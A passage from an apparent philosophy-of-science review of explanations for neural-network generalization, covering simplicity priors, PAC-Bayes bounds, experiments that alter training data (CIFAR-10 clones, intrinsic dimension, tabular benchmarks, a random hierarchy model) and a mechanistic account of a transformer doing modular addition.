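Training data turn the prior into predictions by eliminating functions. Suppose the two-input network has to fit one example, the input (1, 0) with the label 1. Three functions fit: OR, with a prior probability of 1/4, and "copy the first input" and "first but not second", with 1/8 each. Dividing each prior probability by their total of 1/2 gives new probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. This is Bayes' rule for the case where a function either fits the data perfectly or is eliminated.

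For the new input (1, 1), OR and "copy the first input" both give 1, so the network predicts 1 with a probability of 75%. If all 16 functions had been equally likely, eight would have fitted the example and half of those would have given 1. The probability would then have been 50%, the same as without the example, because a learner with no preference among functions learns nothing about inputs it hasn't seen.

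The preference doesn't always help. The prediction for (1, 1) is right three times out of four if the true function is OR, but only one time in four if it is XOR.

### Weakening the preference for simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, point out a weakness in earlier work on the simplicity prior. Researchers usually couldn't change the prior much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their good performance. Mingard and colleagues changed the prior by varying the size of the random weights in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. When the weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the network computes complex functions more often.

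The experiment used networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. It varied the complexity of the target function and σ (from 1 to 8), which sets the typical size of the starting weights. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until it made no errors on them, and was then tested on the other 64. This procedure was repeated from 1,000 random starting points.

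On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 made significantly more errors than those with σ = 1. The σ = 8 networks tended to find functions more complex than the target, while the σ = 1 networks usually found simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did poorly. For comparison, choosing at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing on any target.

The networks with σ = 8 still strongly favored simple functions. By one estimate, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This preference wasn't enough because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. If *P*(*f*) shrinks as 2^−*K*, each level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If *P*(*f*) shrinks only as 2^(−0.9*K*), the functions of complexity 120 together get 1,024 times as much probability as those of complexity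 20. A slightly weaker preference can therefore lead to much more complex solutions.

The networks with σ = 8 had no visible advantage on complex targets to make up for this. Every learner's test error averages 50% over all possible targets, so these networks must do better on some of them. But nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ targets are complex, and an advantage spread over so many would be too small to notice.

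These experiments are closer to interventions in Woodward's sense than the large correlational studies are. In those studies, a measure changed along with the hyperparameters the researchers varied. Mingard and colleagues set the strength of the prior before training and changed the target separately, while the architecture, the number of examples and the training error stayed the same.

But σ also determines where gradient descent starts, which could affect the error without involving the prior, as it did in Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks.

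Mingard and colleagues have a good, though partial, answer to this. They used only the prior and the data, with no facts about the optimizer, to calculate which functions training should find. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits *m* random examples with probability (1 − ε)^*m*. For an error of 10% and 64 examples, that is about 1 in 850. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by this probability, averaged over the five most accurate functions at that level. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, for three targets and both values of σ. So in these small networks, most of the effect of σ probably works through the prior.

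The evidence from images is weaker. In fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, raising σ also raised the test error, and random networks with a higher σ computed more complex functions. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, a strong simplicity bias helped less. But these networks were too large for the Bayesian calculation, so the starting point of gradient descent might explain some of the difference in test error.

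### Changing the activation function

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the prior by changing the activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its output. They used a program to design a new activation function for each task. The program started from a curve with about 50 adjustable points, trained networks with that curve from fresh random weights, and adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. They then measured the complexity of the learned functions by how much the output rose and fell along straight lines between training inputs.

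| Task | ReLU compared with learned activation functions |
|---|---|
| Classifying images in four standard datasets | Almost no difference |
| Predicting the class number of the same images as a quantity | Learned functions clearly better |
| 16 datasets of tables | ReLU usually behind decision trees, learned functions level with them |
| 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition | Average accuracy of 19.9% with ReLU and 61.5% with one learned function for all tasks |

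For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended at a slightly smoother version of it, similar to one many networks already use. For the other tasks, the better networks generally computed more complex functions, although the best complexity varied across tabular datasets. On modular addition, networks with learned activation functions converged about ten times as fast, and the long delay typical of grokking disappeared.

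The second row of the table has the same images and correct classes as the first, and only the form of the answer differs. The structure of photographs therefore can't be the only reason a simplicity bias suits image classification. How people have chosen to write down the labels also matters.

A researcher can choose the activation function before training, just as they can change σ. But Teney and colleagues optimized the activation functions for accuracy, not for complexity, so the functions may have improved accuracy in ways other than by changing complexity. On SVHN, networks with different activation functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity. For modular addition, the search produced wave-shaped functions whose frequency depended on the version of the task. Modular addition is periodic, like the hours on a clock, so these functions probably suit it because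 they are periodic too, rather than simply because they are complex. These experiments give good evidence that the prior affects generalization, but weaker evidence that simplicity is the property of the prior that matters.

A simplicity bias can also lead a network to the wrong pattern. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than guessing when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph.

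The pattern a simplicity bias selects can depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the labels it leaves unexplained. Suppose one rule takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong on 10% of examples, while another takes 100 bits and is always right. Recording the first rule's mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the first rule gives the shorter total up to about 190 examples, and the second does after that. On a partly synthetic benchmark, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data as this theory predicts.

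### Simple in which language?

Even if networks do favor simple functions, we still need to know why simple functions predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the new accounts provide no explanation comparable to the one classical theory gave for simple *classes* of functions.

The classical theorems don't depend on whether the individual functions are simple. Suppose our class consists of ten functions whose output tables we fill in by tossing coins. Each function is about as complex as a function can be, but because there are only ten, the generalization gap with 1,000 training examples is below 5.5 percentage points for all of them, with 95% probability. Conversely, the family of sine curves sin(*αx*) has only one adjustable number, *α*, but its VC dimension is infinite.

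The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language we use to describe it. In the two-input example, copying the first input seems simpler than XOR. But suppose we describe the same situations with different inputs: *u*, which is 1 when exactly one of the original inputs is 1, and *v*, which is the original second input. The original XOR is then a copy of *u*, while the original first input is the XOR of *u* and *v*. Given *u* and *v*, the small network can compute the original XOR but not the original first input.

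Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity often reply that changing the language changes a function's complexity by at most a constant. This constant is the length of a translator that lets programs in one language run in the other, and it doesn't depend on the function. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that the difference for any particular function can still be as large as we like, because we can choose languages that need a long translator. The complete table of a seven-input function takes only 128 bits, so a 1,000-bit translator would make the guarantee useless for these functions.

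Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to explain why a simplicity bias might work:

- **The world is simple.** The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find a general assumption of this kind hard to accept. They add that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but the puzzle is to explain that success.
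- **The data are simple.** People decide what to record and how to classify it, and this may produce datasets with simple patterns. This is less plausible for text from the internet, which people collect with little selection.
- **Simplicity suits some domains.** Researchers can ask which bias fits which kind of data, as Batterman and Woodward do for images. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as a retreat, because it gives up on a general principle like those of the classical theory.

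The results of Teney and colleagues favor the domain-by-domain approach, since ReLU networks' preference for simplicity suited image classification but reduced their performance on many other tasks. The results also give some support to the idea that people help make data simple, because the way the labels were written changed which bias worked best.

### A theorem about prior probability

The best reply for the simplicity account is that it can be stated without the word "simple". The architecture and the way weights are drawn determine *P*(*f*), and theorems connect *P*(*f*) to generalization.

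Pakman and colleagues describe one such argument, which restores the link to small classes. If random weights compute the target function once in a million draws, then a list of random functions drawn before seeing any training data has a 95% chance of including the target in its first 3 million entries. Guess and check goes down the list and stops at the first function that fits the training data, so it never goes past the target. In effect, it chooses from a class of at most 3 million functions, however many the network could compute. By the standard theorem for finite classes, its error with 1,000 training examples is below 1.8%, with a probability of at least 90%.

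Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related bound that doesn't require knowing the target. Let *P*(*U*) be the probability that random weights give the correct labels for all *m* training examples. If training picks functions that fit in proportion to their prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average error satisfies

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/*P*(*U*)) + ln(2*m*/δ)] / (*m* − 1)

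For 10,000 coin-flip labels, *P*(*U*) is typically about 2^−10,000, and the limit is about 50%, which is no better than guessing. For real images, grouped into two classes, they estimated *P*(*U*) with an approximation based on infinitely wide networks. It appears to overestimate probabilities, so the true limits may be higher than these:

| Dataset | Convolutional network: test error | Upper limit | Fully connected network: test error | Upper limit |
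|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The limits are loose, but they rank the datasets correctly and rise with the error as more labels become random. A limit of 13.4% corresponds to a *P*(*U*) of about 10⁻⁶²⁰, which is more than 2,000 orders of magnitude larger than the probability of typical random labels.

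This answers part of the objection and also settles the choice of description language, because the network defines one. If we count −log₂ *P*(*f*) as the length of a function's description, "always 0" takes 2 bits in the two-input network, copying an input takes 3, and XOR has no description. However, the claim that random weights favor simple functions is trivial in that language, since "simple" just means "probable". The claim has content only because these probabilities also correlate with measures of complexity that don't come from the network, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity or the length of the shortest logical formula.

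Both theorems assume that training behaves like random sampling. In the experiments with small training sets, gradient descent usually did better than random sampling, so the prior can't explain all of its success. Mingard and colleagues accept this limit and address only why high-capacity networks generalize at all. They leave open why tuning improves the networks further and how networks learn useful features during training.

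The theorems also do not explain why the correct labels have a high prior probability. In the two-input network, *P*(*f*) is the same whether the correct labels come from OR or from XOR, so the reason the network can learn OR but not XOR must lie partly in the task. For photographs, Batterman and Woodward look for the explanation in how brightness varies across an image.

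## Testing the claim that data structure explains generalization

Batterman and Woodward claim that photographs contain particular statistical regularities and that networks generalize because they learn these regularities. If so, changing the regularities should change how well the same network, trained the same way, generalizes.

### The statistics of photographs

Their first example is a set of photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey park. Their contrast followed a power law. Patterns that repeat *k* times across an image had a strength proportional to 1/*k*^1.81, so doubling *k* cut the strength to about 29%, whether the patterns were coarse or fine. Averaging the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32, which is like zooming out, did not change the distribution of contrast. Even turning every pixel black or white changed the exponent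 only from 1.81 to 1.80.

Ruderman derived a law of this kind from a simple model in which flat cardboard shapes of random sizes, each painted a single shade of gray, are dropped on the ground so that they partly cover one another. Two points have the same brightness if they are on the same shape and unrelated brightnesses otherwise. If the apparent sizes of the shapes follow a power law, so do the correlations between pixels. Under this model, photographs have these statistics because the world consists of objects of many sizes at many distances.

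Noam Levi and Yaron Oz found a similar pattern in image datasets for training networks. They computed how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, then ranked the directions in which the images vary, from most variance to least. Over most of the ranking, the variance along the *i*th direction was proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), with α no higher than 0.5. For random, uncorrelated pixels, the variance would be the same in every direction.

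These results concern pairs of pixels, but Batterman and Woodward argue that telling a cat from a dog requires correlations among three or more. Looking only at pairs can miss such correlations. Suppose an image has three pixels, and the number of white ones is always odd in class A and always even in class B, with all the allowed patterns equally common. In both classes, each pixel is white half the time and any two pixels match half the time, so identifying the class requires looking at all three pixels together.

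### Why most of this evidence is correlational

Batterman and Woodward offer two kinds of evidence that networks use such structure. One comes from Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who studied how the weights in each layer vary together. Before training, the pattern looks like that of random numbers. After training, it has a heavy tail, as the image datasets do, and Batterman and Woodward infer that the weights have taken on the correlations in the data.

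This resemblance doesn't meet Woodward's standard because we can't tell from it how the weights would have turned out if the images had had different correlations, or whether the test error would have changed. A useful control would be to train the same networks on the same images with random labels. If their weights developed the same heavy tails, the tails couldn't explain good generalization.

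The other evidence comes from MNIST. Working with Stephan Wojtowytsch, they turned the digits black and white and calculated how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart are both white. They then added a third pixel at a fixed offset from the first. In the plots, the digits are easier to tell apart with three pixels than with two. But the plots average over all positions in the image, while a network can also use each pixel's position. The bar at the top of a seven, for instance, shows up in the average brightness of single pixels. The plots therefore don't show that a network needs triples of pixels to tell the digits apart.

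The spectra that Levi and Oz measured don't show this either. Batterman and Woodward acknowledge that artificial Gaussian data, which have no structure beyond means and pairwise correlations, can have the same spectrum as photographs. A pattern shared by all image datasets also can't explain why networks make more errors on some than on others.

Their account of smoothness can't explain why the perceptrons in the random-label experiment got about half of the test images right. They suggest that a preference for smooth functions suits photographs because brightness changes slowly from one pixel to the next. But a classifier is a function of the whole image, not of position within it. If we scramble the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image in the same way, neighboring pixels no longer resemble each other. Yet a fully connected network with independent random starting weights treats all its inputs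 alike, so on average it will learn the scrambled images exactly as well as the originals. Smoothness across neighboring pixels may still matter for convolutional networks, which detect local patterns.

Scrambling preserves the correlations among pixels, since each pair or triple still varies together as before. These correlations may be what helps perceptrons. If the images vary mostly in a few directions and the labels depend on those directions, a function with small weights can fit the labels.

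### Is it the data or the function class?

Batterman and Woodward accept their referee's suggestion that a helpful property of the data can sometimes be restated as a limit on the network's effective class of functions. But they maintain that generalization still depends on the data. A network biased toward low-norm functions has the same bias when the labels are random, but fitting those labels requires a function with a much higher norm, and the network generalizes badly.

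They also point to how many examples lie close to the boundary between two classes, a property that can't plausibly be restated in this way. Suppose a mango is good if its softness is above 0.5, and a learner has set the cutoff at 0.45. If softness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the learner gets 5% of mangoes wrong. If no mango has a softness between 0.4 and 0.6, it gets none wrong. The classifier and the class of functions are the same in both cases. Batterman and Woodward think photographs are favorable in this respect, because few are halfway between a cat and a dog.

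Sterkenburg and colleagues draw a distinction that further weakens the objection. A learner can *restrict* its class by excluding some functions, or it can merely *prefer* some functions to others that fit equally well. The same networks can fit random labels, which shows that a preference for low norm excludes nothing. Describing this preference as a smaller class is therefore misleading.

This reply shows that the data matter, but not which of their properties matter. To find out, researchers need to change one property at a time.

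### What a good change to the data requires

Researchers can use artificial or altered data to set a property that they could otherwise only measure. But the change counts as an intervention on that property only if other relevant properties stay the same, including the difficulty of the task, which is the one most easily overlooked.

Suppose an image has two pixels, each equal to the correct label, +1 or −1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. We change only the correlation between the two pixels' noise and leave the distribution of each pixel alone. The best possible classifier takes the sign of the two pixels' sum.

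| Correlation between the noise in the two pixels | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.3% |
| 0 | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 12.4% |

Noise tends to cancel out when it is negatively correlated and adds up when it is positively correlated. If a network's error rose from 9% to 14% as the correlation went from 0 to 0.5, no classifier could avoid 4.5 of those 5 points, so the increase would be weak evidence that networks handle correlated pixels badly. The experimenter should therefore know the lowest possible error in each condition, or at least show that it doesn't change. In the mango example, the margin between the classes could mislead in the same way.

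An effect found in artificial data may not appear in photographs, so the result also needs to be tested on natural data. Few experiments meet all of these requirements.

### Imitations of CIFAR-10

The experiment closest to Batterman and Woodward's claim, which they cite, is in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022). Refinetti et al. trained networks on imitations, or "clones", of CIFAR-10 and tested them on the real images. The simplest clone draws each class from a Gaussian distribution with the same pixel means and pairwise correlations as the real class. Two others use image generators, which also reproduce some of the correlations among larger groups of pixels. Each network started from the same weights whichever dataset it trained on. The table shows how long a ResNet-18 trained on each clone performed as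 well as one trained on real images.

| Source of the training images | What they have in common with CIFAR-10 | Steps with the same test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | Means and pairwise correlations | About 50 |
| One generative adversarial network per class | The same, plus some higher-order correlations | About 1,000 |
| A diffusion model | More of the higher-order correlations | About 2,000 |

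This suggests that the network relies first on means and pairwise correlations and only later on more complicated correlations. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in other architectures, including a vision transformer, and in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

They explain why this might happen with a model of a single unit that separates two classes of points. The points of each class fill a rectangle. To a first approximation, the gradient step depends only on the difference between the average inputs of the two classes, so the unit begins by separating the averages. The next approximation adds pairwise correlations, and a later one adds correlations among four inputs. Correlations among three add nothing because the rectangles are symmetric. The boundary is always a straight line, so the unit uses more complicated statistics of the data without computing a more complicated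 kind of function.

This is an intervention on the training data, and the Gaussian clone is a fairly clean one. Refinetti and colleagues matched its means and pairwise correlations to those of the real images and removed nearly all other structure. For the first generator, they switched from ordinary adversarial training to the Wasserstein version because the ordinary method produced convincing pictures with the wrong pairwise correlations.

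The generators changed the labels as well as the correlations. A ResNet-18 with 94% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images assigned only 80% of the adversarial network's images to the intended class. Some of those images may not resemble their class, which would amount to label noise. Another classifier labeled the diffusion clone's images, so its mistakes became part of the training data. The networks trained on these clones may have fallen behind partly because of label errors, not only because the correlations were wrong.

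No clone can match the data's correlations among up to three pixels and have none of a higher order, because a distribution with any genuine correlations beyond pairs has infinitely many orders of them. Such a clone would allow a cleaner experiment, but researchers can still compare two distributions that agree up to the third order and differ after that.

The experiment also answers a narrower question than why networks generalize. It shows which statistics help to classify real images, and roughly when networks begin to use them. Since the training images came from a clone and the test images were real, a network could do badly because the two didn't match, even if it would have generalized well to new images from the clone. Testing whether higher-order correlations make the generalization gap smaller would require both training and testing on each distribution.

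Which clone produces better accuracy on real images depends on the network. A two-layer network was more accurate after training on the Gaussian clone, while the convolutional LeNet was more accurate after training on the adversarial one. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that precise pairwise correlations matter more for a simple, fully connected network than the higher-order ones that the generator adds. Both networks did well on real images after training on Gaussians alone, so means and pairwise correlations explain part of their success.

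### Changing the number of dimensions

Images vary in fewer independent ways because their pixels are correlated. An ImageNet picture consists of 150,528 numbers, but *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that between 26 and 43 variables are enough to describe how such pictures differ. The estimates are 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 7 to 13 for MNIST. They come from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbors, since the number of neighbors grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one of them includes four times as many neighbors, and in *d* dimensions it includes 2*ᵈ* times as many.

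To test whether this intrinsic dimension affects learning, they used BigGAN, a generator that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. They let 16, 32, 64 or all 128 vary and fixed the rest at zero. They then trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish two breeds of dog, the basenji and the beagle, until it fitted every training picture, and tested it on 1,700 others. The network needed more training pictures to reach the same error when more of the numbers varied. To control for the number of pixels, they also changed the size of the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across, which made little or no difference.

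It is less clear that they changed the dimension as much as they intended. These are their estimates for the basenji pictures:

| Free numbers | Estimate from 3 nearest neighbors | Estimate from 20 nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.5 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.3 |

Doubling the free numbers from 64 to 128 didn't raise the estimate. Either the pictures didn't become more varied, or the method can't detect higher dimensions from 10,000 pictures. Either way, we can't tell how much the two conditions actually differed.

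Freeing more numbers may also make the breeds harder to tell apart. Suppose they differ in a single feature, which averages −1 for basenjis and +1 for beagles, and each free number adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best possible classifier then misclassifies 0.6% of pictures with 16 free numbers and 11% with 64. More training pictures can't remove those errors. Pope and colleagues name the separation between classes as another factor that affects generalization.

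They tried two other ways to raise the dimension. They added random noise to each CIFAR-10 image, which raised the estimate from about 20 to 136 but also obscured part of the image. They also applied up to four kinds of distortion, such as rotation and shear, to a dataset of printed letters, which raised the estimate from 1.8 to 6.1. In both cases, higher-dimensional data generally took more examples to learn. The same pattern mostly held across unaltered datasets, with some exceptions when there were few training examples. Because each method has different side effects, their agreement is better evidence than any one alone.

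### Tables, trees and networks

Batterman and Woodward predict that networks should do worse on data without the structure of photographs, and they cite tables as confirmation. The columns of a table might be age, income and postcode, and neighboring columns need not be similar. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared networks with tree-based models on 45 such datasets, using at most 10,000 training examples in the main comparison. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data on a single column, such as by whether age is above 40, and the best models combine many trees. The tree-based models still performed better after about 400 random hyperparameter settings had been tried for each dataset.

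Tables differ from photographs in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which property of tables is responsible for the gap. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore altered the tables and measured how the gap changed.

| Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|
| Smooth the training labels, so that similar rows get similar answers | Trees lose much of their accuracy, networks hardly any |
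| Remove the least important columns | The gap between simple networks and trees narrows |
| Add columns of random numbers | The gap widens |
| Rotate the data, so that each new column mixes all the old ones | Networks overtake trees |

Rotation is the cleanest of these interventions. It changes only what each column means, preserving the distances between examples, the labels and the lowest possible error. Before a rotation, a tree can represent "age above 40" with a single split. Afterward, the same rule involves several columns at once, and the tree can only approximate it with many splits. The ResNet performed about equally well before and after rotation, while the trees got worse and fell behind it. The networks' disadvantage therefore depended on the meaning of individual columns, which trees can exploit and the ResNet can't.

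The random columns are a better controlled test of dimension than the generated dogs. They raise the dimension of the data without changing the lowest possible error, because they are unrelated to everything else. They hurt simple networks more than trees, so the effect of dimension depends on the learner. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a theorem by Andrew Ng that helps explain this. In the worst case, if rotating the data doesn't change a learner's predictions, the number of examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

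Smoothing is harder to interpret because it changed only the training labels. The trees may have lost accuracy because they fit the smoothed labels closely and were then tested on the original ones. Still, smoothing hardly affected the networks, so they probably hadn't been learning the irregular details.

The prediction about tables hasn't held up. *TabArena* (2025) rates models by how often they beat one another. The benchmark's 51 datasets were selected from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). After several versions of each model were tuned and combined, two networks, RealMLP and TabM, had ratings of 1569 and 1552, against 1532 for LightGBM, the best tree-based model. This was roughly a tie, since the margins of error overlap. By September 2026, networks were clearly ahead. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a network that ranks first on *TabArena* and six other benchmarks.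 It is pretrained on artificial tables and makes predictions for a new table directly from that table's labeled rows. The best model on *TabArena* without such pretraining was also a network, RealMLP. Ordinary networks, tuned and combined, still had the highest scores on very large tables and on those where the test rows came from a later period or a new group.

Networks have improved on tables even though tables still lack the structure of photographs, so that structure isn't necessary for networks to generalize well. Batterman and Woodward limited their claim to networks "as currently configured", and it may have been true of those networks, but then the explanation has to include the network as well as the data. Prior Labs credits the latest gains to several changes, including wider layers, artificial tables that better resemble difficult real ones, and a new way of encoding each cell.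 The encoding treats each column separately and picks up small differences between values, which fits the weaknesses Grinsztajn and colleagues found. Since the changes were made together, the overall improvement doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### An artificial hierarchy

With fully artificial data, researchers can specify the structure exactly and predict how many examples a network will need. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built a task in which small parts combine into larger ones, much as edges form an eye and eyes form part of a face. Each class can produce any of *m* groups of high-level features, each of those features can produce any of *m* groups of lower-level features, and so on through *L* levels. The network sees only the symbols at the lowest level and has to name the class. Groups that stand for the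 same feature are called synonyms.

The random hierarchy model, as they call it, has far too many possible inputs to memorize. But Cagnetta and colleagues predicted that a deep network would need only about *n* × *mᴸ* examples, where *n* is the number of classes. These are the numbers for eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight synonyms and groups of two:

| Levels | Symbols in each input | Possible inputs | Predicted number of examples |
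|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | About 280 trillion | 32,768 |

The prediction comes from estimating how many training examples are needed before a network could detect that two groups of symbols are synonyms. Because the rules are random, some groups occur more often in one class than in another, and synonyms share the same pattern of frequencies across classes. If there are *v* symbols at each level, there are *mv* possible groups at the bottom. A class can lead to a given position in *mᴸ* ways, so it reaches each group in about *mᴸ*/(*mv*) ways. Random variation in this number makes a group's frequency differ between classes by a fraction of about √(*mv*/*mᴸ*). With *P* training examples, each combination of class and group appears about *P*/(*nmv*) times, so the sampling error is about √(*nmv*/*P*). This error is smaller than the real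 difference once *P* is greater than *n* × *mᴸ*.

Convolutional networks with one more layer than the hierarchy needed about the predicted number of examples to make less than a tenth as many errors as guessing. At the same number of examples, swapping one synonym for another no longer changed their internal representations. Recognizing synonyms is therefore a plausible mediator between the correlations in the data and the low test error.

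Cagnetta and colleagues then removed the correlations by choosing rules under which every group is equally common in every class. The network, the number of classes and the hierarchy stayed the same, and a perfect classifier was still possible. But the deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The failure was clearest with more than two symbols.

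This experiment is the strongest evidence in this section that a property of the data causes generalization. In the tested version, every possible string of symbols occurs both with and without the correlations, so only the labels differ. The margin changes slightly, because removing the correlations makes the labels more sensitive to changes in the features. With eight symbols, changing one of the two features directly below the class changes the class about 89% of the time under random rules and every time without correlations. This difference seems too small to explain a fall from nearly perfect accuracy to chance.

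On the original task, with its correlations intact, two-layer networks still needed to train on a large share of all possible inputs. So did deep networks in a "lazy" setting, where the weights hardly move and the network learns no new features. Learning from few examples required both the correlations and a network that could build features from them.

The task also shows that deep networks can generalize without several other properties. Every string can occur, so the data have no low-dimensional structure. The correct function isn't smooth, because changing one symbol often changes the label, and it depends on all of the input rather than a small part. Low dimension and smoothness may still help with photographs.

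Whether photographs resemble this hierarchy is much less certain. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, which gives an estimate of 1,250 to 33,750 training examples needed. They consider this comparable to what modern networks need. But the range is wide, and nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in a photograph. With four levels, the same formula would give 6,250 to 506,250. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest testing language models by swapping synonyms in a text and checking whether the models' internal representations stay the same. If the representations stayed the same only once the training text was large enough to reveal the relevant correlations, that would be much better evidence than the CIFAR-10 estimate that the explanation applies to natural data.

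## Whether reverse-engineered circuits explain generalization

Most of the experiments so far changed something before or during training and measured the error afterward. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study the trained network and try to work out, step by step, how it computes its answers. If they find that a network follows a correct method, that may explain its success on new inputs without appeal to flatness, norms or priors.

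### Explaining with parts

This research fits the mechanistic account of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* traces much of the account's influence to a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. They define a mechanism, roughly, as a set of parts and activities organized so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end condition (as given in Franklin-Hall 2016, *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*). To explain how a heart pumps blood, for example, one describes how its chambers contract in turn while the valves keep the blood from flowing back.

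Not everything in a heart helps it pump, so the account needs a way to tell which parts belong to the mechanism. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarizes mutual manipulability, the test Craver proposed in 2007. Changing the part must change what the whole does, and vice versa. For example, blocking a valve changes the pumping, and making the heart pump harder changes how the valve moves.

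Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini objected that a part's activity is included in the activity of the whole, so nobody can intervene on one independently of the other. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied with a revised test, based on the idea that a relevant part lies causally between the mechanism's input and output. Baumgartner and Casini argue against that version in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. The dispute matters less for neural networks than for brains, because a network's hidden units lie between its input and output. A researcher can change the input and record a unit's activity, or overwrite that activity and record the output.

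### A circuit that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37). The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested on the rest. It soon fitted the training pairs perfectly, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

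The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours. The number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how large a step around the circle each number takes. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the network does by multiplying sines and cosines:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

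sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*

Finally, it gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) · cos *wc* + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) · sin *wc* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

Addition modulo 5 is small enough to do by hand. With *k* = 1, each step around the circle is 72 degrees, so 3 becomes (−0.809, −0.588) and 4 becomes (0.309, −0.951). The first formula gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. The scores are:

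| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 2, which is the remainder of 7 after division by 5.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, so a slight inaccuracy could put the wrong answer ahead. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and no wrong answer would total more than 2.6.

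### Removing and keeping parts

Sines and cosines could fit a network's activity well without producing its answers. Nanda and colleagues tested this by changing the trained network and measuring its loss. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas made of sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
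| Keep only the ten combinations of hidden units that carry the sine and cosine of the sum for each circle | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten combinations and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last row shows that the network depends on these ten combinations. That alone would be weak evidence, since a network can depend on a part that doesn't explain its answers. But the network does even better with only these ten combinations, so they are enough to produce the answers.

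Craver's test also requires changes in the other direction. When the two input numbers change, the hidden units respond as the account predicts. The activity of one unit, for instance, rises and falls with frequency 42.

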